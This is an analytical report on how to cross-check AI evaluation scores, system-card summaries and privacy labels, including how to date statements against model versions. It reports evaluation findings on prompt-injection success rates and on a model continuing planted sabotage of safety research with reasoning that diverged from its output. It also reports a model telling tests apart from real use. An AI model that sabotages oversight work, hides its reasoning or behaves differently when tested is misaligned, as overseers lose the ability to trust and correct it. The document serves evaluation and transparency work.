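Outsiders can cross-check few published evaluation results, because usually only one organisation has reported a score for a given model on a given test. When two organisations have reported scores, the scores often differ, but both can be right if the organisations ran the test differently. Comparing a system card's summary with the detailed results in the same card is more useful, and can show where the summary is too favourable.

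### Why scores are hard to compare

A score, unlike a yes-or-no entry on a privacy label, depends on the version of the model, the part of the benchmark (a standard set of test tasks), the prompt, the tools, the number of attempts and the scoring rule. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 has an example of each of these factors. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5, the public version, has extra safeguards.

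| What differs | Test | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Version of the model | Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line coding tasks) | Mythos 5: 88%; Fable 5: 84.3% |
| Part of the benchmark | FrontierCode (tasks from open-source projects) | Fable 5: 29.3% on the "Diamond" tasks, 46.3% on the "Main" tasks |
| Prompt | Conversations about suicide and self-harm | Fable 5: 58% appropriate responses without Anthropic's standing instructions, 96% with them |
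| Tools | Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions) | Mythos 5: 59.0% without tools, 64.5% with them |
| Number of attempts | Attacks through instructions hidden in a tool's output | Mythos 5: 0.1% chance of success with one attempt, 4.8% with 100 |
| Scoring rule | Attacks through instructions hidden in web pages | Mythos 5: success in 29.7% of attempts, or at least once in 55% of scenarios |

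All these figures can be correct. Software that took 59.0% from one document and 64.5% from another, without noting the tools used, would wrongly report a contradiction.

### How Evaluation Cards lines up scores

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, describe software that gathers scores from leaderboards, testing tools and volunteers into one database. In June 2026 it held about 102,000 results for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. The software works in four steps:

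1. It splits each record into single scores. One record for GPT-4o held scores on five benchmarks and their mean. The software stored six results and marked the mean as a summary, to keep it out of the rankings.
2. It maps names to fixed identifiers. It first looks for the exact name in a table of known aliases, then ignores capitals and punctuation, so that "MMLU-Pro" and "mmlu pro" match. Finally, it removes a few suffixes, such as those for compressed copies of a model. If nothing matches, it keeps the original name and flags it for human review.
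3. It gives each score a path from a family of benchmarks down to a metric. "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" becomes MATH (the family), Artificial Analysis (a collection of benchmarks), MATH-500 (the benchmark), advanced maths (the part of it) and accuracy (the metric).
4. It computes four signals, which warn readers about gaps and conflicts.

The second step is the least reliable. Reuel and colleagues checked 200 model names, 200 metric names and 200 benchmark names by hand. The software had handled 98.3% of the model names correctly, but only 86.7% of the metrics and 77.4% of the benchmarks. If errors were independent and equally common across all results, only about 66% of results would have all three names right (0.983 × 0.867 × 0.774). The software can create false conflicts by merging two different benchmarks, or hide real ones by splitting one benchmark in two.

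The table shows how the software computes each signal and what it found:

| Signal | Computation | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Flag a result if the temperature or the maximum output length is missing. For agents, also require the testing software, the plan and the limits. | 96.5% of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric flagged |
| Completeness | Average how fully the record for a benchmark fills 28 fields | Median of 10.7% |
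| Provenance | Record who reported the score and whether anyone else did | One party only for 98.2% of 49,865 pairs of model and benchmark |
| Comparability | Flag scores that differ by more than 5% of the metric's scale | 94 of 181 metric groups with several organisations flagged (51.9%) |

For comparability, the calculation is:

divergence = (highest score − lowest score) / (top of the scale − bottom of the scale)

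The software applies it to different setups from one organisation and, separately, to scores from different organisations.

### What the findings mean for a contradiction check

Only one score is available for 98.2% of the pairs, so these pairs cannot be checked for contradictions. The other 1.8%, about 900 pairs, rarely allow a comparison either. Only 181 metric groups have scores from several organisations.

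This probably explains why Reuel and colleagues report divergence in 7.2% of the pairs with several reporters but in 51.9% of the metric groups. The first percentage seems to include many pairs whose reporters used different metrics. For instance, 166 models have scores on the MMLU-Pro benchmark from at least two organisations, but the software flagged only six for disagreement between organisations. One large test suite uses the metric "COT correct" (correct answers after step-by-step reasoning) for MMLU-Pro, and the software treats that metric as separate from plain accuracy.

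Roughly half of the scores that can be compared therefore diverge, but that rate comes from a tiny and unrepresentative sample. Some of the apparent conflicts may also come from comparing different models. The paper's example for MMLU-Pro is Llama 3.2, which scored 20.9% according to Hugging Face and 61.8% according to Arcadia Impact. Meta released Llama 3.2 in sizes from 1 billion to 90 billion parameters, and the 41-point gap looks more like the difference between a small model and a large one than between two tests of the same model.

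A reviewer would normally settle such a case by checking the settings, but they are mostly missing. The maximum output length is absent from 95.6% of the combinations and the temperature from 93.9%. Output length can greatly affect a score. In its June card, Anthropic attributes a changed score on OSWorld-Verified, a test of operating a computer, to a bug fix and to raising the output limit from 16,000 to 128,000 tokens per turn.

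The shared database may be missing settings that the tester reported in the original publication. Anthropic states that it used "default sampling settings", which is useful to a reader but would leave a field for the exact temperature empty. The fields for an agent's plan and limits are empty in every agentic result, which suggests that testers don't publish this information in a form the database can use.

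Developers documented their tests less well than outside testers did. For 180 pairs reported by both a developer and an outside tester, the developers' results had none of the basic settings filled in, compared with 16.6% for the outside testers' results.

### Three scores for one model

Anthropic's June card reports three scores for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1. The "harness" is the software that gives the model its tasks and carries out its commands.

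| Score | Who ran the test | Harness | Reasoning effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81% | Harbor, which maintains the official leaderboard | mini-SWE-agent | Extra high |
| 83% | Anthropic | mini-SWE-agent | Extra high |
| 83.4% | Not stated | OpenAI's Codex | Not stated |

The 83.4% comes from a different harness, so it doesn't conflict with the other two. The harness can affect the result considerably. Anthropic had just stopped using an older harness because it caused 2.7 times as many timeouts.

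The difference between 81% and 83% is more interesting, because the model, harness and effort were the same. The documented setup doesn't explain it, which leaves undocumented differences, such as the computers used, and chance. Terminal-Bench has 89 tasks, and Anthropic ran each one five times for its own models. If Harbor and Anthropic both did the same for GPT-5.5, each score rests on 445 trials:

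standard error of one score = √(0.82 × 0.18 / 445) = 1.8 percentage points

The standard error of the difference between two such scores is about 2.6 points. This somewhat overstates the noise, because both organisations used the same tasks, but a 2-point gap could still easily be chance. The two scores therefore don't contradict each other, and if anything, Anthropic's run successfully replicates Harbor's.

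Anthropic used the 83.4% score for GPT-5.5 in its summary table, the highest of the three and so the least flattering to its own models. The table places it beside an 88% for Mythos 5 from a different harness, but labels the GPT-5.5 score "Codex CLI", so a careful reader can see the difference.

Some gaps between reported scores are too large to be explained by chance. Reuel and colleagues found scores for GPT-5 on MATH-500 ranging from 84.7% on LLM Stats, a site that compiles scores, to 98.9% from Artificial Analysis. With 500 questions, the standard error of the lower score is about 1.6 points. They reasonably think a difference in setup is likely, but mismatched names could also produce such a gap.

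A fixed threshold of 5% is too crude for comparing reported results. It would miss the 3.7-point gap between Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on Terminal-Bench, even though that gap has a known cause. In 20.9% of Fable 5's trials, a safeguard stopped the model and the older Claude Opus 4.8 finished the task. On a benchmark such as RiemannBench, which has 25 problems, a chance difference of two problems would exceed the threshold. A checker should calculate the expected noise from the number of tasks and attempts, where the documents give them.

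### What reports on safety tests leave out

Readers need more than a safety test's settings to interpret it. They also need to know who ran it, what access the testers had and who paid them. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) looked for this information in 20 evaluation reports published between October 2023 and February 2025. Some came from developers, such as Google and DeepSeek, and others from outside testers, such as the non-profit METR and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body.

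The team scored each report on nine items, giving 0 points for no information, 1 for minimal information and 2 for comprehensive information. The reports averaged 1.25 for what was tested and 1.15 for how, but only 0.35 for the testers' access and resources and 0.15 for the integrity of the process, which covers how the developer or institution chose and paid the testers.

Only seven of the 20 reports specified what access or resources the testers had. Three described selection, conflicts of interest or contracts, but mostly for people hired to provide human comparison scores rather than for the testers. No report stated what would make its findings obsolete, such as further training of the model.

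These gaps limit what a document check can conclude. If one report finds that a model resists misuse and another finds that it doesn't, the second team may have tested it without safeguards or had three months to test it instead of three days, and the reports may not mention either difference. The scores measure how much the reports disclosed, so a low score doesn't mean the test was bad.

The sample is also old. UK AISI is fairly open about its access in its statement in the June 2026 card. The institute tested a pre-release version at a temperature of 1.0, could read the model's full reasoning, and used a non-public connection that showed the model's output probabilities. It also listed substantial limitations, but did not state how long it had access to the model or on what terms.

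### Does the summary match the results?

The Centre for AI Security and Safety (CAISS), part of the Norwegian research institute Simula, compared the June card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. According to *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the card reports several safety regressions, but "quietly beneath a reassuring headline". This criticism is fair for prompt injection (attacks through hidden instructions), partly fair for sabotage of safety research, and weak for self-harm.

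| Subject | Anthropic's summary | Detailed results |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Fable 5 is "our most robust generally-available model" | With the safeguards then in use, web-page attacks succeeded in 6.5% of attempts on Mythos 5 and 0.5% on Opus 4.8 |
| Sabotage of safety research | "Somewhat more vulnerable" to continuing misbehaviour that a tester has planted | Mythos 5 continued planted sabotage in 14% of cases, compared with 1–2% for earlier models |
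| Self-harm | "Some regressions", which new instructions in the Claude app "largely dealt with" | Fable 5 responded appropriately in 58% of conversations without the instructions and 96% with them |

Most of the prompt-injection results support Anthropic's claims. Mythos 5 had the best result so far on an outside benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. In coding, attacks on it succeeded in 0.45% of attempts, compared with 7.03% for Opus 4.8 and none for Mythos Preview, an earlier restricted model. But the web-browsing result is an exception to the claim about Fable 5, which uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5. The executive summary mentions only the coding, computer-use and Gray Swan results. Anthropic discusses the problem openly in the detailed section. It had developed new safeguards that stopped every attack in the test, but had not yet deployed them.

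Software could find this kind of mismatch. "Most robust" is a claim about every comparable result, so a checker could search the card's tables for a test where another public model did better.

The sabotage result depends on the test. When UK AISI gave Mythos 5 the role of an AI research assistant, the model never compromised safety research on its own initiative. In a second test, UK AISI gave it a planted record in which it had already begun to sabotage the work. Mythos 5 actively continued the sabotage in 14% of cases, compared with 2% for Mythos Preview and 1% for both Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. When it continued and the planted record included reasoning, its reasoning did not match its visible output 69% of the time, which UK AISI treats as a sign of covert behaviour.

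Simula describes this as a roughly sevenfold increase over older versions in the chance that the model will undermine safety research. The ratio is correct for Mythos Preview, but Simula doesn't mention that the beginning was planted, so a reader would think the model undermines the research unprompted.

Anthropic's wording, by contrast, tends to play down the result. The card describes a sevenfold increase, which UK AISI called "noteworthy", as "somewhat more vulnerable", and the executive summary doesn't mention it. Anthropic's launch post describes misaligned behaviour as low and similar to that of Opus 4.8. That accurately reflects the company's own automated assessment, but the post doesn't mention UK AISI's result. In Anthropic's favour, the card includes UK AISI's conclusions at length, and UK AISI itself was unsure what they mean for real use.

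The executive summary states the regression on self-harm, so the criticism of a reassuring headline is weak here. The figures are also imprecise enough that their ranges overlap. Without the app's instructions, Mythos 5 responded appropriately in 54% of conversations (± 14 points) and Mythos Preview in 70% (± 13). "Largely dealt with" is still somewhat generous, because the new instructions did less to stop the model from validating self-harm as a way of coping, and companies that build on the model without the Claude app have to write their own instructions.

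CAISS also objected to the original design of a safeguard that altered the model's abilities while it was running, making it perform worse on some advanced tasks without explicitly telling users. In the revised card of 11 June, Anthropic describes a replacement that passes such requests to an Opus model and, in its own apps, notifies the user.

CAISS found similar regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. It also judged that Anthropic disclosed more than OpenAI or Google did about competitors' scores and about test questions that had leaked into the training data.

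Anthropic had run its own check of the document before publication. It gave Mythos Preview a near-final draft of the alignment section and access to many of the company's internal Slack channels, and asked whether the draft misrepresented or left out anything important. The model judged the draft fair, but noted that it didn't describe every problem fixed during development. Anthropic considered the review broadly reasonable but slightly more positive than the model's own list of concerns justified. Such a check can find problems that the company discussed but never published, which a comparison of public documents can't. But outsiders can't repeat it, and the reviewer was another of Anthropic's models.

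### Testing a model again and recording an app's traffic

Independent re-testing is the closest equivalent to recording an app's traffic, since both check what a product does instead of what its developer wrote. The first big difference is that anyone with a suitable phone can record an app's traffic without asking the developer, while Mythos 5 was available only to selected partners, and UK AISI needed Anthropic's cooperation to test it before release. By the time Simula published its summary, Anthropic had shut down both models worldwide to comply with a US export-control order, so outsiders could not re-test even the public one.

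CAISS also complains that several of the card's strongest benchmark results depend on internal testing software, large computing budgets or settings that the public can't use. Other results are easier to check. The developer of the coding tool Cursor ran its own benchmark on Fable 5. Petri, an open-source tool for testing model behaviour, lets outsiders run a smaller version of Anthropic's behavioural audit. UK AISI and Meridian Labs, the non-profit that maintains Petri, used it to compare models from several developers. Mythos 5 roughly tied with other recent Claude models for the best result on nearly all the measures.

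Evidence against a reported evaluation result is also less clear-cut than evidence against an app label. If a label omits location, one message containing the user's coordinates is strong evidence against it, unless an exemption applies. A model can behave differently each time, so a single failure rarely contradicts a reported rate. With Anthropic's updated safeguards, no web-page attack on Mythos 5 succeeded in 129 scenarios with ten attempts each. Even if all 1,290 attempts were independent, a true success rate of up to about 0.23% (3/1,290) would be compatible with that result, so one successful attack by an outside tester would not show that the card was wrong.

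A re-test, like a traffic recording, can miss behaviour that the test doesn't trigger. Models may also recognise that they are being tested. UK AISI asked models to tell records of real use from artificial copies, and Mythos 5 was right 84% of the time, compared with 60–78% for three earlier models. UK AISI therefore could not be confident that good behaviour in its tests would carry over to real use. Some apps also resist monitoring, but usually by crashing or refusing to run, which the tester notices.

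When an outside evaluator publishes its own report on a test, a checker could also compare it with the developer's account, without access to the model. Anthropic published its system card for Mythos Preview in April 2026 and the next day corrected its account of findings by Eleos AI Research, an outside evaluator, to match the latest version of Eleos's report.

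## What if the two documents were written at different times?

Two accurate documents can seem to contradict each other if they describe different versions of an app or model. For apps, this probably explains few of the reported mismatches, because most labels rarely change and careful audits collect both documents within days of each other. The problem is bigger for AI models, because a system card usually describes a model at its release, and the developer may keep changing the product under the same name.

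### False contradictions and hidden ones

Suppose a running app starts collecting users' locations in March, and the developer updates the label and the policy on the same day. A checker that saved the label in February and the policy in April will find that the label omits location and report a contradiction, even though the published label and policy agree.

An old copy can also hide a real contradiction. Balash, Ali and colleagues (2022), in *Longitudinal Analysis of Privacy Labels in the Apple App Store*, describe the app of First Command Bank, which serves US military families. Its label listed seven categories of data until October 2021, when the bank changed it to "Data Not Collected". The researchers saw no matching change in the app, which still showed customers their accounts and transactions. They conclude that the developer knew the new label was wrong, though somebody may have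 filled in the form badly. A checker that compared a copy of the label from September with a later policy mentioning financial data would find that they agree and miss the false label that replaced it.

Even when a checker saves both documents on the same day, both may be out of date. If a developer changes an app without updating either document, the two still match.

### Why labels and policies change at different times

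Khandelwal, Nayak and colleagues (2023), in *Unpacking Privacy Labels*, emailed Android developers whose labels had changed or looked inconsistent. They analysed 225 of the replies in detail and found six reasons for updating a label:

- a new feature, most often an advertising or analytics library
- a change in the law
- a change in Google's rules
- a warning that Google would reject the app's updates
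- an internal review
- the discovery that the label was wrong

Some of these reasons also apply to the policy. One developer who had added advertisements to an app had to change the app's policy as well. But a developer who is warned about an incorrect label may not need to change the policy, and a company may revise a shared policy because of its website or another app.

Some developers had added features without updating the label, which left what Khandelwal and colleagues call a "residual label". Apple requires an app without a label to add one with its next version, and it lets developers revise a label at any time. But it doesn't require them to review an existing label.

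The first label therefore matters a lot, and developers may fill it in hastily. Balash and colleagues found that "Data Not Collected" appeared on half of the labels developers were required to add and about 42% of those they added voluntarily.

### How often do labels change?

The two longitudinal studies found very different rates of label change. Khandelwal and colleagues took ten snapshots of Google Play between June 2022 and May 2023 and found that 40% of apps changed their label at least once. Balash and colleagues took 50 snapshots of the App Store between July 2021 and October 2022. Only 18,698 of about 1.1 million labelled apps (1.7%) changed their "privacy types", the label's top-level statements about whether the app collects data, links it to users or tracks them with it.

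The second figure leaves out smaller changes, such as a new data category under an existing heading, but the gap remains on a more comparable measure. About 89,000 Google Play apps switched between reporting that they collect data and reporting that they don't, in roughly equal numbers each way. At most 18,698 App Store apps did so, even though the App Store study covered about twice as many labelled apps.

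Timing probably explains much of the difference. The Google study began a month before the deadline for completing the form, when many developers were still learning how to fill it in. Apple's labels had been in use for seven months when the other study began. The 40% figure is therefore probably higher than it would be in an ordinary year.

A label that rarely changes can stay wrong for a long time. U-Haul's truck rental app had a "Data Not Collected" label when Balash and colleagues began their study, even though screenshots on the same store page showed users' addresses and payment details. U-Haul changed the label in May 2022, but the new label still omitted addresses and payment details.

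Evidence from Arkalakis and colleagues suggests that a gap of a few months seldom affects whether an app has a discrepancy. They saved Android labels every day and compared each app's behaviour with its label from the day they downloaded the app. They tested 4,157 apps in both March and June 2023:

| Result | Apps |
|---|---|
| Undeclared data in both months | 3,282 |
| Undeclared data in March only | 81 |
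| Undeclared data in June only | 72 |
| No undeclared data in either month | 722 |

The result changed for 153 apps, or 3.7%. Some of those changes may come from the test itself, since a run does not trigger everything an app can do.

The details changed more often. By September, 179 apps were collecting data that their labels had listed in March but had since dropped, and 270 were sharing such data. A checker using the March labels would have missed these omissions.

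### How audits keep the gap short

Jain and colleagues collected App Store listings and then privacy policies between 29 and 31 January 2023. They ran dozens of browsers in parallel and retried pages that had failed to load.

The Google Play figures give a rough idea of how much this helps. If 40% of labels change over the study's 345 days at a steady rate, then after *t* days:

share of labels changed = 1 − 0.6^(t/345)

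That is about 0.4% after three days and 9% after two months. Policies change too, so the share of pairs affected would be somewhat higher.

Khatun and Bello collected their documents over two months, with separate programs for labels and policies. Both programs skip documents they have already saved, so rerunning them doesn't update old copies. Some labels may therefore be weeks older than the policies they were checked against. But a 9% chance that a label changed is far too small to explain omissions in over 90% of apps. The researchers suggest collecting the same apps' documents repeatedly, which would show how long mismatches last.

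A document can also change after researchers collect it. Silva and colleagues downloaded their policies in the first half of 2024 but did their manual audit in December 2025, so a link that was broken or led to the wrong page in the audit might have worked when the software used it. For links that led to a page without the policy, the software had also found no data types in 2024, which suggests that the problem already existed. Khedkar and colleagues warn that some labels may have changed since their test in November 2023. A reviewer should therefore open the current versions of both documents before contacting a developer.

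### What a system card describes

A system card can go out of date even if nobody retrains the model. Claude Fable 5's results on self-harm, for example, depended heavily on Anthropic's standing instructions. If a developer rewrites such instructions after release, the card's figures may no longer match what users get.

Developers handle later changes differently. Anthropic revised its card for Fable 5 two days after publication, and the new edition describes a replacement for the safeguard that CAISS criticised. Anyone who compared the new safeguard with the first edition would report a contradiction that the revised card resolves.

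Google DeepMind sometimes refers readers to an older model's card for information about a newer model, as with Gemini 3.1 Pro. If Google edits the older card, the information about the newer model changes even though the newer card stays the same. A checker should save both cards on the same day and treat them as one document.

### The legal deadlines

The law sets separate deadlines for the main AI documents. The table draws on DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) for the SB 53 rules, and on the European Commission's guidance for the rules on training-content summaries.

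| Document | First version | Later versions |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 transparency report | By the time the developer deploys a new frontier model | By the time it deploys a substantially modified one |
| Safety framework | In force since January 2026 for large developers | Review at least once a year, and publish any material change with a justification within 30 days |
| EU training-content summary | By the time the model reaches the EU market, or by 2 August 2027 for models released there before 2 August 2025 | Every six months, or sooner for a material change, but only if further training on new data changes the summary's contents |

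One event can therefore set several deadlines. If a developer retrains a model in March, California may require a new report immediately and the EU an updated summary some months later, while the developer's framework stays the same. During those months, the report and the summary can differ without either being late.

The 30-day rule can cause a similar mismatch. If a developer changes its framework on 1 April, it has until 1 May to publish the new version. A system card released on 15 April could follow rules that the public hasn't seen, and a checker would compare the card with the old version.

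It is also unclear which changes trigger the 30-day deadline. DLA Piper notes that SB 53 does not define a "material modification" of the framework. The National Law Review says developers must update the framework within 30 days of "any material change", which could include a change in their practices. In DLA Piper's more detailed account, the deadline applies only when the developer modifies the framework itself. If that is right, a developer that changes its practices but not its framework has no 30-day deadline, though it may be violating the framework.

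The EU guidance is ambiguous too. It allows six months for some updates, but also states that the provider should publish the updated summary "in parallel with the modified model". The provider probably has to update the summary at once after a material change, but can leave small additions to the training data until the next six-month date.

The summary should at least be easy to date, because it must name the models or versions it covers and give the date of any update. An SB 53 report must include the model's release date, but this helps only if the developer also makes clear when it has modified the model.

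### Can a checker rely on version names?

Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues (2024) studied 52,227 language models in *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* and found 148 different ways of naming them. Of the changes to the files that hold a model's weights, 40.87% appeared in neither the version name nor the documentation. A card could therefore describe one set of weights while users downloaded another under the same name.

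Closely related models can also have different names. Ajibode and colleagues give the example of one developer's "test_classifier" and "emotion_text_classifier", which came from the same original model and had nearly identical configurations. A checker that relied on names would treat them as unrelated.

In ordinary software, version numbers often follow a convention called semantic versioning. Developers change the first number when the new version may not work with users' existing programs, and a later number for smaller additions or fixes. Hugging Face had no such convention for models. New major versions involved more changes than minor ones (31 on average, compared with 10), but the kinds of change did not differ significantly, so users couldn't tell what kinds of change to expect when a model went from version 1 to version 2.

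These results are from 2024, and naming may have improved since. Hugging Face keeps a history of each model's files, so a checker can avoid relying on names by recording the exact revisions of the weights and card it used. For a model that users can reach only through a company's servers, the checker has to record the most specific identifier the company provides and the date of the test.

### A procedure for dated statements

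A checker can avoid most of these errors by attaching a version and dates to every statement, not just to every document, because one system card may report results for a pre-release version, the released model and a planned safeguard.

1. Record which version each statement describes, when the statement began to apply and, if it no longer applies, when it stopped. For test results, include the safeguards and standing instructions in the version.
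2. If two statements describe the same version, compare them as usual. If the developer has corrected one of them, use the correction.
3. If they describe different versions, label any mismatch "out of date" and identify the older statement.
4. If the version of either statement is missing, label the mismatch "version unknown". The publication date alone doesn't settle this, because a new page can repeat old information.
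5. Check whether each document describes the version now in use. If it doesn't, mark it "out of date", even if it agrees with the other documents.

Suppose a developer releases an invented model on 10 January with a system card and an EU training-content summary. On 10 March, it retrains the model, partly on users' chats, and announces this in a short update note. It keeps the model's name and changes neither document. A checker compares the available statements on 20 April:

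| Item | First statement | Second statement | Check without dates | Check with dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on users' chats | Card (January version): no | Summary (January version): no | Match | Match for January, but both documents are out of date |
| Training on users' chats | Summary (January version): no | Update note (March version): yes | Contradiction | Summary out of date |
| Newest training data | Card (January version): June | Summary (January version): September | Contradiction | Contradiction |
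| Harmful requests refused | Card (January version): 98% | Outside test in April (March version): 91% | Contradiction | Card out of date |
| Longest input | Card (January version): 128,000 tokens | Undated help page: 200,000 tokens | Contradiction | Version unknown |

Without dates, the check reports four contradictions, but only the one about the newest training data is established. It also reports that the card and the summary agree about users' chats, which is true but would mislead anyone using the model in April.

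The 91% refusal rate may show that retraining made the model less safe, so the reviewer should report it even though it doesn't show that the card was wrong about the January model. To find out whether retraining had this effect, a tester would have to run the same test on both versions, which is possible only if the January version is still available.

The developer also can't excuse the mismatch by saying that a document was out of date. The retraining changed an answer in the EU summary from "no" to "yes", which is probably a material change, so the developer should have published a new summary in March. If the retraining had only added a few more web pages of the kind already listed, the January summary might still have been acceptable in April. In California, a new transparency report was due by 10 March if the model is a frontier model and the retraining modified it substantially. The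 reviewer should therefore report the date of the retraining along with the mismatch, because the missing update may itself be the violation.
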